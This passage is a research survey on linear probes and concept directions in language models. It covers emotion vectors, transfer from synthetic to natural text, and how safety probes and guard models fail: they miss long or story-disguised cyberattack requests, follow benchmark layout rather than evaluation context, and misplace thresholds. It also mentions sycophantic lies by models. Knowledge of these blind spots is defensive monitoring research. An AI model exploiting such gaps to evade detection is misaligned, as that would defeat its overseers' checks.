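With only 45 emotions, the interval for Gemma's valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference from Claude could be chance. Static embeddings account for much of the valence result. Stories about happy characters contain more pleasant words, and averaging the embeddings of those words is enough to arrange the emotions roughly from unpleasant to pleasant. A valence direction that works on natural text may therefore be responding largely to individual words. The arousal result depends much more on the model's layers. This holds even when neutral directions are not removed, where the arousal correlation was 0.28 for static embeddings and 0.62 at layer 31.

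Hollowell nevertheless doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it lined up with the second axis only in the later layers and only with the full set of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

### Where the emotion vectors peak

Hollowell then scored 47,274 documents token by token, using four public collections that included web text and conversations with chatbots. For each vector he found the highest-scoring token. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6 percent), that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark or symbol, a space or a function word such as "the". Hollowell calls this count a minimum because he didn't judge whether the other top tokens, which were content words, were related to the emotion. Some clearly unrelated passages scored very high, including a patent for a combustion engine that was among the top passages for both "desperate" and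 "surprised".

As a baseline, Hollowell ran 200 random directions through the same analysis, and 66.0 percent of their peaks fell on numerals or punctuation, compared with 51.5 percent for the emotion vectors in that comparison. Extreme scores seem to be common on these tokens whatever the direction, though somewhat less so for emotion vectors. The 14.5-point gap is less certain than it looks because the 171 emotion vectors are far from independent. For example, eight of the ten vectors for joyful emotions peaked on the same token.

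The vectors for fear overlap just as heavily. Hollowell took the 20 highest-scoring windows of text for each of 16 fear vectors and found only 72 different peaks among the 320 windows. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 windows. Many of the passages describe racing hearts, and Hollowell compares the whole group of vectors to a single detector for racing hearts. Nobody could tell the "frightened" vector from the "nervous" one by reading such lists, even if the two differ in ordinary text.

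Hollowell also checked whether the peak falls on the emotion word when the document contains it. Of the top 20 documents for every emotion, 3,420 in all, 148 contained the word, and the peak fell on it in nine of those, or 6.1 percent. The top documents average about 1,150 tokens, so a randomly placed peak would have a less than 0.1 percent chance of landing on a word that occurs once. The peak therefore falls on the emotion word far more often than it would by chance, although the word usually isn't the highest-scoring token.

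A peak on a token other than the emotion word need not count against a vector, because the stories used to compute the vector never contained that word. Each vector also comes from averages over long stretches of text, so the average over a passage is a fairer score than its highest token. Finally, Hollowell cites a 2023 study by Tigges and colleagues, which found that models partly summarise sentiment at punctuation marks and names.

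The last of these reasons doesn't cover every case. For 36 emotions, the peak fell on the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which one of the collections uses to hide people's names. In Hollowell's example, "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the digit comes before "overjoyed", so its activation can't contain anything about that word. The activation could summarise only earlier text, or the peak could be an accident of how the model processes the placeholder. Most of the 36 emotions, such as embarrassment and gratitude, involve other people. Passages about these emotions often contain names, which fits either explanation.

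### Two further checks on the natural documents

Hollowell asked whether emotions with similar vectors also have high scores on the same tokens. For each of the 14,535 pairs of emotions, he correlated the two vectors' scores across tokens and compared the result with the vectors' cosine similarity. The two measures agreed closely across pairs (r = 0.907). He then subtracted each document's average score so that its overall topic couldn't produce the agreement, and r fell only to 0.895.

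The calculation used only the 723 top-scoring documents, about 1.5 percent of the corpus, because Hollowell had stored the scores of individual tokens only for those. The result therefore doesn't describe ordinary text. There is also a mathematical reason to expect agreement. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' scores would equal their cosine similarity exactly, whatever the vectors represented. Real activations don't vary equally, so the agreement isn't automatic, but the figure of 0.907 still needs a baseline. Rotating all 171 vectors together at random would provide one, because it would keep every cosine and remove the connection with emotion. If the rotated vectors also gave about 0.9, the original result would not be evidence about emotion.

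The other check compared each vector's scores on its own stories with its scores on the natural documents. Every vector scored higher on its stories, by at least 1.01 standard deviations of the natural-text scores and by a median of 2.08. The gaps were smallest for general distress, such as "upset" and "troubled", and largest for distinctive states such as "playful". Hollowell points out that the vectors should be expected to score high on the stories they came from. The natural documents also weren't labeled for emotion, so the comparison can't show how well the vectors separate natural passages that express an emotion from those that don't, or how many emotional passages they miss.

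### Changing who wrote the stories

All of Hollowell's vectors come from Claude's fiction, so they could reflect how Claude writes about emotions. To test the effect of the writer, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, 2026) had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, write stories for the same 171 emotions, then extracted vectors from each model with each set of stories.

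| Highest correlation at any layer | Apertus's stories | Gemma's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, Apertus reading | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Valence, Gemma reading | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Arousal, Apertus reading | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Arousal, Gemma reading | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The choice of which model wrote the stories affects the arousal correlations but hardly affects the valence correlations. Both models gave higher arousal correlations with Gemma's stories, so the difference can't come from each model doing better on its own stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and physical signs of arousal, though they haven't tested this.

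They used nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the Anthropic and Hollowell studies, so their vectors are noisier. They also measured arousal only along the second axis, whereas Hollowell found that arousal in Gemma 2 is often spread over the second and third axes. At layer 26, the second axis alone gave a correlation of 0.41, and the two together gave 0.71. Part of the low arousal correlation with Apertus's stories could likewise be due to arousal information that lies along another direction.

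Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, varied the source more widely. They built vectors for six emotions in three models that accept both text and images, using stories by three models, two collections of photographed faces, and two sets of generated images. For each model and source, they measured how similar the six emotions were to one another, then compared these patterns of similarity. The median agreement was 0.95 between models using the same source, but 0.66 between sources in the same model. Each comparison used only 15 pairs of emotions. Changing the source also often meant switching between text and pictures, so the 0.66 doesn't measure the effect of a new story writer alone. As in the other studies, valence was steadier than arousal.

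### Directions built from labelled natural text

Directions can also be computed from natural text. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models. They used 7,417 texts from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, and tested each direction on 879 other comments from the collection. AUROC averaged only about 0.61 across all layers and emotions in both models. After they removed neutral directions using Anthropic's method, the average rose to 0.88 in the smaller model and 0.89 in the larger.

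A single dominant direction seems to explain this large gain. At the layers that Khan and colleagues chose for their later experiments, one direction accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance in neutral comments. Even a slight tilt towards such a direction can make a concept direction much worse at separating categories. Suppose an emotion shifts the first coordinate by 1, and that coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.6. The second coordinate is unrelated to the emotion but has a standard deviation of 20, and its category averages differ by 0.12 by chance. The difference of means is then (1, 0.12), and the second coordinate adds a standard deviation of 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 to the scores. AUROC along this direction is 0.61, compared with 0.88 without the second coordinate.

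Removing the shared variation helps a trained probe much less than it helps a single fixed direction. Khan and colleagues also trained logistic regression on the eight emotion scores to tell positive tweets from negative ones. Accuracy in the smaller model was 88.7 percent with the original directions and 88.0 percent with the cleaned ones. Training can combine the scores so that the shared variation cancels, which is not possible with a single fixed direction.

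These AUROC values come closer to a test on natural text than anything in the story-based studies, because people labelled the comments. But every test comment expressed one of the eight emotions, so the values measure how well the "fear" direction separates fear from emotions such as anger or joy, not how often it would wrongly flag the neutral comments that make up much of ordinary text.

Khan and colleagues also tested transfer to a new kind of text by training classifiers that combine a model's own preference for "positive" or "negative" with the eight emotion scores, then applying them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews. For classifiers trained on tweets, adding the emotion scores had improved accuracy on other tweets by 6.3 percentage points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger. On the Amazon reviews, the gain shrank to 0.5 points in the smaller model and became a loss of 0.3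 in the larger. Classifiers trained on film reviews kept their gains, which were already small. Film reviews are closer to product reviews than tweets are, which may explain the difference.

### Genre probes on synthetic and natural text

Benchmark results on synthetic and natural text can be mistaken for a transfer test. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise a text's genre from Mistral-7B's activations, averaged over the text. Their best probe reached an F1 score of 0.98 on synthetic text and 0.71 on CORE, a collection of real web pages. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that belong to the genre with the share of the genre's texts that the probe finds. They averaged F1 over genres so that rare genres counted as much as common ones.

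It would be natural to read the drop from 0.98 to 0.71 as the cost of moving to natural text. But Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained a new set of probes on each collection, using 80 percent of the texts for training and 20 percent for testing. No probe trained on synthetic text ever scored a web page. The two tasks also differ in most other respects:

| | Synthetic text | CORE |
|---|---|---|
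| Source | Mistral-7B-Instruct | web pages |
| Unit | paragraph-sized chunks | whole texts |
| Genres | 5, such as code, speech and narrative | 8, such as news report, sports report and opinion |
| Labels | by GPT-4, with mistakes removed by people | existing labels, merged into broader groups |
| Smallest genre | 290 chunks | 214 of about 23,300 texts |

Code is easier to tell from narrative than sports reports are from other news reports. Removing mislabelled chunks probably also removed some of the hardest cases. Any of these differences could explain the lower score on CORE, and a probe trained on one collection and applied to the other might score much lower than 0.71. Still, the probes did better than the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised Mistral, which shows that genre is partly readable from activations in natural text.

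A transfer test would need a genre that both collections contain. Instructional text is the obvious choice, with 1,159 synthetic chunks and 214 CORE web texts. The researcher would compute a direction from the instructional chunks and the other synthetic chunks, apply it unchanged to the web texts, and report its AUROC alongside that of a direction fitted on the web texts. Less than 1 percent of the web texts are instructional, so a useful detector would also need a very low false-alarm rate. If it flagged 5 percent of the other texts, it would raise more than 1,100 false alarms, when only 214 texts are instructional.

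## Finding out why separation falls

Suppose a direction for abstractness has an AUROC of 0.98 on controlled prompts and 0.76 on encyclopedia sentences. The drop alone doesn't reveal what went wrong, and the right repair depends on the cause. There are four main possibilities:

- More spread: varied contexts move texts up and down along the direction, so the categories overlap more even if their averages are as far apart as before.
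- A shift: every score rises or falls by about the same amount, so a threshold set on the controlled prompts is in the wrong place.
- A different direction: the categories are also separate in natural text, but along another direction.
- A surface cue: the direction responded to something that went with the labels in the controlled prompts, such as the frame, and that doesn't go with them in natural text.

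A uniform shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can't explain a fall from 0.98 to 0.76, but any of the other three causes could. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical questions in textbook wording. The probes lost an average of 0.095 AUROC on three other styles of wording, with the largest loss on notes. Here too, the loss could come from extra spread, a different direction or a cue in the textbook wording.

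### The train-and-test table

The main diagnostic is to fit one probe on each kind of text and test both probes on held-out texts of both kinds. These results are invented:

| | Tested on controlled text | Tested on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on controlled text | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Trained on natural text | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The refitted probe scores 0.93 on natural text, so the categories are still largely separable there, and the controlled direction misses much of the difference. It also scores 0.95 on the controlled prompts, so one direction works for both kinds of text. Fitting on the controlled prompts apparently gave the first probe a worse direction, perhaps because the frame was easier to use than the concept.

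If the refitted probe scored 0.60 on the controlled prompts instead of 0.95, the test would not have found a single direction that works for both kinds of text. The model might represent the concept differently in each, or each probe might have learned a cue that exists only in the text it was fitted on, such as the frame in the prompts or words about quarries in the encyclopedia.

Now suppose the refitted probe reaches only 0.77 on natural text. Changing the direction gains almost nothing, so the likely cause is extra spread that no linear probe can avoid. But wrong labels also lower the measured AUROC. If a share $e$ of the labels in each category is wrong at random, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes $A(1-2e) + e$. With 10 percent wrong, 0.98 becomes 0.88, and label errors alone would lower it to 0.77 only if 22 percent were wrong. Too few training texts could also lower the refitted probe's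 score. The researcher should train both probes on the same number of texts and check whether the refitted probe is still improving as more are added.

### When only the threshold fails

The table contains only AUROC values, so it doesn't show whether there was a uniform shift. In the earlier example with averages of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1.5 was 93 percent accurate. If both averages rise by 2 in natural text, the order of the texts is the same, so AUROC stays at 0.98. But the threshold is now half a standard deviation below the concrete average, so the probe classifies 69 percent of the concrete texts as abstract, and accuracy falls to about 65 percent. Raising the threshold to 3.5 restores accuracy to 93 percent.

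*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes a way to find the new threshold by replacing each score with the percentage of harmless examples from the same collection that score lower. In the example, a score of 1.5 is higher than 93 percent of the concrete controlled prompts, so the equivalent threshold in natural text is 3.5, which is higher than 93 percent of the concrete sentences. This method requires some natural texts that are known to lack the concept. An earlier version of the paper's code mistakenly compared both the scores and the threshold with the same collection, which left every decision unchanged.

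A new threshold helps much less if the signal is weaker. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) simulated both a shift and a weaker signal. A pure shift left AUROC unchanged, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5 to 55 percent. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC by up to 0.13. Refitting the threshold recovered 91 percent of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17 to 37 percent of that lost to a weaker signal.

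In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested real guard models (separate classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs) on cases about data protection, healthcare and financial rules. The guards' makers had trained them mainly for safety.

| Guard model | AUROC | F1 at its own threshold | F1 after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
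| WildGuard | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |

Qwen3Guard ranks the cases well by compliance, although the F1 scores in the third column alone would suggest that it can't detect compliance at all. Ten labelled pairs were enough to recover most of the lost F1. Llama Guard 3 improved less, as expected from its lower AUROC.

### Telling spread from a weaker difference

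When the ranking gets worse, the averages and standard deviations along the original direction give a first indication of the cause. For example, the category averages might start 3 apart with a standard deviation of 1, and the AUROC might then fall to 0.76, which corresponds to a d-prime of 1. If the averages are still 3 apart but the standard deviation has risen to 3, the cause is extra spread. If the standard deviation is still 1 but the averages are only 1 apart, the direction captures less of the difference between the categories, which suggests a different direction or a surface cue. This check is useful even when a refitted probe does well, because refitting can sometimes find a direction that avoids the extra spread.

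Matched pairs allow a more specific test. Suppose each pair contains an abstract and a concrete sentence on the same topic, and the topic shifts both scores equally. Suppose also that the category averages differ by 2, each sentence's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and topic shifts have a standard deviation of 1.7. AUROC over all the sentences is then 0.76, but the abstract sentence scores higher than its partner in 92 percent of pairs, because comparing partners cancels the effect of the topic.

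*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a gap of this kind in probes for harmful requests. Five probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 matched pairs of harmless and harmful prompts. Within pairs, however, the probes scored the harmful prompt higher 83 to 93 percent of the time, so differences between pairs seem to account for part of the drop. Choosing a new threshold on matched pairs still left an error of 23 to 33 percent, which is about what we would expect from the lower AUROCs. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest possible error is 22 percent at an AUROC of 0.86 and 35 percent at 0.70.

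### Comparing the two directions

A researcher who suspects that natural text has its own direction can compare the direction fitted on natural text with the one fitted on controlled prompts. A cosine of 0.40 between them looks low, but sampling noise makes even directions fitted on separate halves of the same dataset differ, so the cosine between those halves is the right baseline.

Varshney gives a formula for difference-of-means directions. With $n$ texts per category, $d$ coordinates, and category averages that lie $\rho$ standard deviations of one coordinate apart, the expected cosine between halves is about

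$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Each half has $n/2$ texts per category, so noise adds $4d/n$ to the squared length $\rho^2$ of each fitted direction, but on average it adds nothing to their dot product. With 200 texts per category, 4,096 coordinates and $\rho = 8$, $\kappa$ is 3.1 and the expected cosine between the two directions is 0.44.

Natural text often has more spread than controlled prompts, so directions computed from two halves of it may agree less. Suppose the directions from two halves have a cosine of 0.44 for controlled prompts and 0.40 for natural text, and a direction from half the controlled prompts has a cosine of 0.36 with one from half the natural texts. Dividing 0.36 by $\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.40}$ gives 0.86, an estimate of the cosine without sampling noise, so the two directions are similar. If the cosines between halves had been 0.95 and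 0.90, the same calculation would give 0.39, and the difference would be real. Noël found a low cosine between directions from different framings, which noise can't explain because directions from the same framings agreed almost perfectly.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, Varshney found that directions from two halves of the data agreed at 0.978 to 0.994, depending on the layer. He then compared the original model's direction with that of a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. Their cosine was 0.965, lower than the 0.980 (standard deviation 0.005) between halves of the data within the compressed model, so the direction had turned slightly. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison and divides the data by patient. In a study of words, the researcher would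 divide it by word.

Even a real difference in direction may not matter for transfer. Activations vary a lot along some directions and barely at all along others, and a probe's weights on the latter hardly affect its scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

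The cosine between two probes' directions, weighted by the covariance of the test activations, equals the correlation between the probes' scores on the test texts. For example, the directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of −0.6. If the two activation coordinates are uncorrelated across the test texts, with variances of 1 and 0.01, the weighted cosine is 0.92, so the two probes rank the texts very similarly.

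Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. Some of that agreement is built in, because each probe was nearly perfect on its own dataset, and any probe whose scores correlate highly with those scores must also do well there. The weighted cosine also requires a probe fitted on the test data, so it is more useful for explaining a transfer result than for predicting one.

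The truth probes in this study, mostly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, are an example of directions that differ between kinds of text. Probes trained on one of five types of statement, such as definitions, empirical facts or facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to the other types. Their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, although a probe trained on such lies scored above 0.95 on held-out ones. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists but that training on a single type of text fails to find it. That is plausible, but a joint probe might also succeed by adding up several specialised directions. Leaving one type of lie out of the joint training would test this.

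### Crossing the cue with the concept

Transfer can be poor because the original probe learned a surface cue or because natural text represents the concept along a different direction. The train-and-test table can't reliably distinguish these explanations, since a probe refitted on natural text can do well in either case. To separate them, the researcher has to vary the suspected cue independently of the concept. Viliana Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this for evaluation awareness, where format and context usually vary together.

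Devbunova built four sets of prompts, one for each combination of format and context. The evaluation prompts in their usual benchmark format were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The deployment prompts in their usual casual format were users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to make deployment prompts in benchmark format. The evaluation prompts in casual format were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

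The standard probe learned only from the two usual sets, which had matched lengths. The crossed probe learned from all four. Both were logistic regressions on the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Prompts | Format | Context | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | benchmark | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
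| Rewritten ShareGPT | benchmark | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MuTual | casual | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT | casual | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe's output matched the format almost perfectly, regardless of context. The result was nearly the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. Rewriting the user messages in an academic tone, without a benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was detecting the layout rather than formal language. Devbunova also found that some rewritten questions included answers. Before she removed these, the standard probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations, so the included answers had partly hidden the effect of the format.

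It is less clear what the crossed probe learned. Each of the four sets comes from a different source, and the probe's test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts. It could have scored this well by learning to tell MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual from ShareGPT, original or rewritten. Devbunova also acknowledges that MuTual's opening lines are only a stand-in for a casual evaluation.

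Her own results on safety benchmarks strengthen this doubt. The crossed probe classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, although both collections exist to test models. A stricter experiment would test the probe on sources it wasn't trained on, including a new benchmark and a new set of casual test questions. If the probe still classified those correctly, source recognition would be a much less likely explanation.

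Another way to expose a cue is to change what the label depends on while keeping the rest of the text the same. Sadhu and colleagues gave detectors a rule, such as a requirement to delete data within 90 days, and a case in which a company kept data for 400 days. Every guard model and probe they tested was equally accurate when they removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. One guard identified the relevant clause 91 to 95 percent of the time, yet its verdicts barely changed when the researchers substituted a permissive clause. They then crossed two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicted the label, and found the same failure. The detectors seem to respond to how much a case sounds like a violation.

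### Probes for harmful requests

Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests show that a rotated direction can affect a probe's performance less than a change of test set does. He applied the base models' probes unchanged to the versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning and to the developers' chat versions. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in these versions, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

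A turn of 35 degrees may not reduce separation much. If both categories form round clouds of equal size, turning the direction by an angle $\theta$ multiplies d-prime by $\cos\theta$, which is 0.82 at 35 degrees. An AUROC of 0.90 would then fall to about 0.85. In the versions trained on reasoning, Tsatsos found that the probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the available d-prime, more than expected from the angles. Part of the turn may lie in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

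Moving from XSTest to OR-Bench caused much larger problems. A threshold that caught 90 percent of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of toxic OR-Bench prompts. The probes' default threshold caught more of them, but it also caused the many false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures:

| OR-Bench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
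|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts caught at the XSTest threshold | 19% | 22% | 22% | 34% |
| Toxic prompts caught at the default threshold | 67% | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Harmless prompts flagged at the default threshold | 29% | 35% | 42% | 29% |
| Accuracy at the default threshold, averaged over the two categories | 69% | 62% | 64% | 76% |
| Best accuracy that the AUROC allows, with normal scores | 68% | 62% | 65% | 76% |

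The threshold chosen on XSTest was badly placed for OR-Bench, and a new one would help. But the default threshold already does about as well as any threshold could, so moving it to reduce false alarms would mean missing more toxic prompts. Those errors come from how the probe ranks the prompts. Tsatsos never trained a probe on OR-Bench, so the results don't show whether another direction would rank them better.

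A threshold that works on one model can also fail on another. On the versions trained on reasoning, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts at the default threshold, although their AUROC was within 0.05 of that on the original models.

### Long inputs in Gemini

Natural text can be far longer than controlled prompts, which makes it very important how a probe combines its token scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which they made by combining short requests with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

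| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention, a learned weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, highest token scores in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens, highest window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

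Averaging fails because the attack is a small part of the input. If 500 tokens score 3 on average and 900,000 tokens of code score 0, the attack raises the overall average by less than 0.002. Taking the highest score avoids that problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt has about a 1 percent chance of causing a false alarm at 1,000 tokens and is almost certain to cause one at 900,000. Taking the highest average over a short window reduces both problems, since a single extreme token has less influence.

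Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the window method for further experiments, and their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. No probe was best on every kind of test. The window probe still missed 42 percent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. All these error rates use thresholds chosen on short prompts, so we would need AUROC on the long inputs to tell how much of each failure came from the threshold.

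### Which kinds of text the training data cover

If natural text needs a different direction, the obvious remedy is to train on more varied text. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied how much variety different concepts require. He trained probes in Gemma-3-27B-IT to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and he tested the probes for each concept on four to six kinds of conversation. For high stakes, these included chatbot conversations, clinical documents and doctor-patient dialogues.

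For each kind of test conversation, Checkervarty compared training on examples of that kind with training on the whole mixture and on the mixture without that kind. He measured data needs by the number of examples that gave half of the total improvement in AUROC. These are medians for the synthetic data:

| | High stakes | Harmful reply | Follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, same kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
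| Examples needed, whole mixture | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Improvement kept without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind, tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A probe learns all three concepts about equally fast when it is trained on the right kind of example. For high stakes, nearly any kind of conversation works. For following instructions, examples of needless refusals do little to help the probe recognise replies that contradict their source, so the training data need to include both kinds. The individual estimates are very uncertain, but the order was the same in real conversations.

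The average directions for different kinds of conversation were nearly perpendicular for all three concepts, but a direction from one kind still classified the others with an AUROC of 0.82 for following instructions, 0.85 for harmful replies and 0.95 for high stakes. The low cosine similarity between these directions was therefore a poor predictor of how well they transferred.

Checkervarty also gives a rule for estimating how much more data a mixture needs than a single kind. The multiplier is $1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$, where $K$ is the number of kinds and $T$ is the AUROC between kinds. For six kinds and a $T$ of 0.80, it is 3. The measured median multiplier for following instructions was about 5, so the rule gives only a rough estimate. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 kinds in real data and 8 of 13 in synthetic data.

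More synthetic text can't always replace natural text. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind levelled off at an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on synthetic conversations typically levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the concept, and did worst on following instructions. Adding more synthetic examples of the same kind didn't remove the difference, but better descriptions of the target text raised the AUROC, in one case by as much as 0.23.

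### Choosing a remedy

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC holds up but accuracy falls | shift | set a new threshold on natural text |
| Averages stay apart, standard deviation rises | more spread | average several scores, or fit a direction that discounts the extra variation |
| Transfer is poor, a refitted probe does well, and the original direction passes tests that cross the suspected cues | different direction | train on both kinds of text and test on a third |
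| The score follows the cue when cue and concept are crossed | surface cue | rewrite the prompts so that both categories contain the cue equally often, then refit |

The threshold is the easiest thing to check, but checking it can still take many texts. A researcher needs about 300 natural texts without the concept, and the detector must flag none of them, to be 95 percent confident that it raises false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of such texts. Averaging scores helps reduce their spread only if they vary independently. Ten sentences from one article about quarries are all affected by its topic, so averaging their scores won't remove that effect. If the concept appears only in a short passage of a long document, averaging would weaken its signal, and the highest window score is a better measure.

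If a probe relies on a surface cue, refitting it on natural text is a risky fix, even when the refitted probe does well. The new probe may rely on words about quarries and governments instead of the frame, and it would score just as well on held-out encyclopedia sentences. Testing it on "limestone" in a paragraph about tax law and "censorship" in one about mining would reveal the problem.

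## Judging whether a concept direction is real

Even a direction that passes every test on natural text may not be "real" in the sense that another researcher has in mind. Researchers use the word for at least four properties:

- Readable: the direction separates the categories in texts that played no part in fitting it.
- Specific: it responds to the concept and not to something that goes with the concept.
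- Stable: refitting it on other texts gives nearly the same direction.
- Used: the model's output depends on it.

### The case for each standard

Readability is useful in practice because people can search and filter text with a direction that correctly ranks new sentences by abstractness, whatever happens inside the model. But readability is easy to achieve. The classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.993 on evaluation-awareness prompts used only word counts, so a high score alone is weak evidence about the activations.

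Specificity matters because people rely on a direction's name. Someone who monitors a chatbot with a "deception" direction will be misled if it responds to every kind of wrongdoing. But researchers can only rule out the alternatives they think of, and even their labels may not mean what they intended. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, studied 17 concepts using pairs of passages written by language models, one expressing the concept and the other supposed to lack it. When people checked a sample, 14 of the concepts received at least 76 percent favourable ratings, but causation and deception received only about 63 percent and moral valence 45 percent. The passages that should have been morally neutral tended to describe something bad, so the moral valence direction runs from bad to good rather than from no moral content to some. The pairs separate cleanly either way, so measuring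 separation could not have revealed the problem.

Stability is worth testing because if two halves of the data give very different directions, the concept's name has no single direction to refer to. However, a surface cue can produce an extremely stable direction, as Noël found when the framings stayed the same and only the tasks changed. An unstable direction may just need more data. With 250 pairs per concept, Henry found that directions from two halves of the data had an average cosine of 0.97 in seven models but only 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B. In that model, a probe trained on one half of the pairs still classified the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999, depending on the concept. Henry estimates that the difference of means in Gemma 2 2B would need about 15 times as many pairs to be as stable as in GPT-2.

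A claim that a direction is stable has to specify the layer, because a direction that is stable at one layer can differ from the same concept's direction at another. Henry divided each model into ranges of layers, each containing one peak in separation, and compared the directions at the start and end of each range. The average cosine similarity across 493 combinations of concept and model was 0.285. Directions at the start of a range are noisier, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

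The argument for requiring that the model use a concept direction is that "the model represents abstractness" normally implies that the representation affects what the model does, not just that abstractness can be worked out from the activations. The best objection is that testing for use requires altering the activations, which may make the model behave in ways it never would otherwise. Use also depends on the task, since a model might need abstractness to explain a metaphor but not to add two numbers.

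A direction used as a detector needs only to be readable and specific in the texts it will be run on. It can flag the right messages even if the model doesn't use it, and even if another sample would have given a different direction. A claim about how the model works needs evidence that the model uses the direction, and evidence for the other three properties can't replace it.

### Why a model may not use a direction that a probe can read

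A probe can use anything in an activation, but later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Activations also carry a lot of information that the current task doesn't need. For example, they must encode which word the model has just read, and a probe can use the word's identity to predict whether it is long, rare or abstract.

A nearly perfect detector can have almost no influence. Suppose, for example, that a concept raises two coordinates of the activation by 1 each, and that their standard deviations within each category are 1 and 0.2. The best linear probe divides each shift by that coordinate's variance, which gives the direction (1, 25) and a d-prime of 5.1. The difference of means is (1, 1), with a d-prime of only 2.0.

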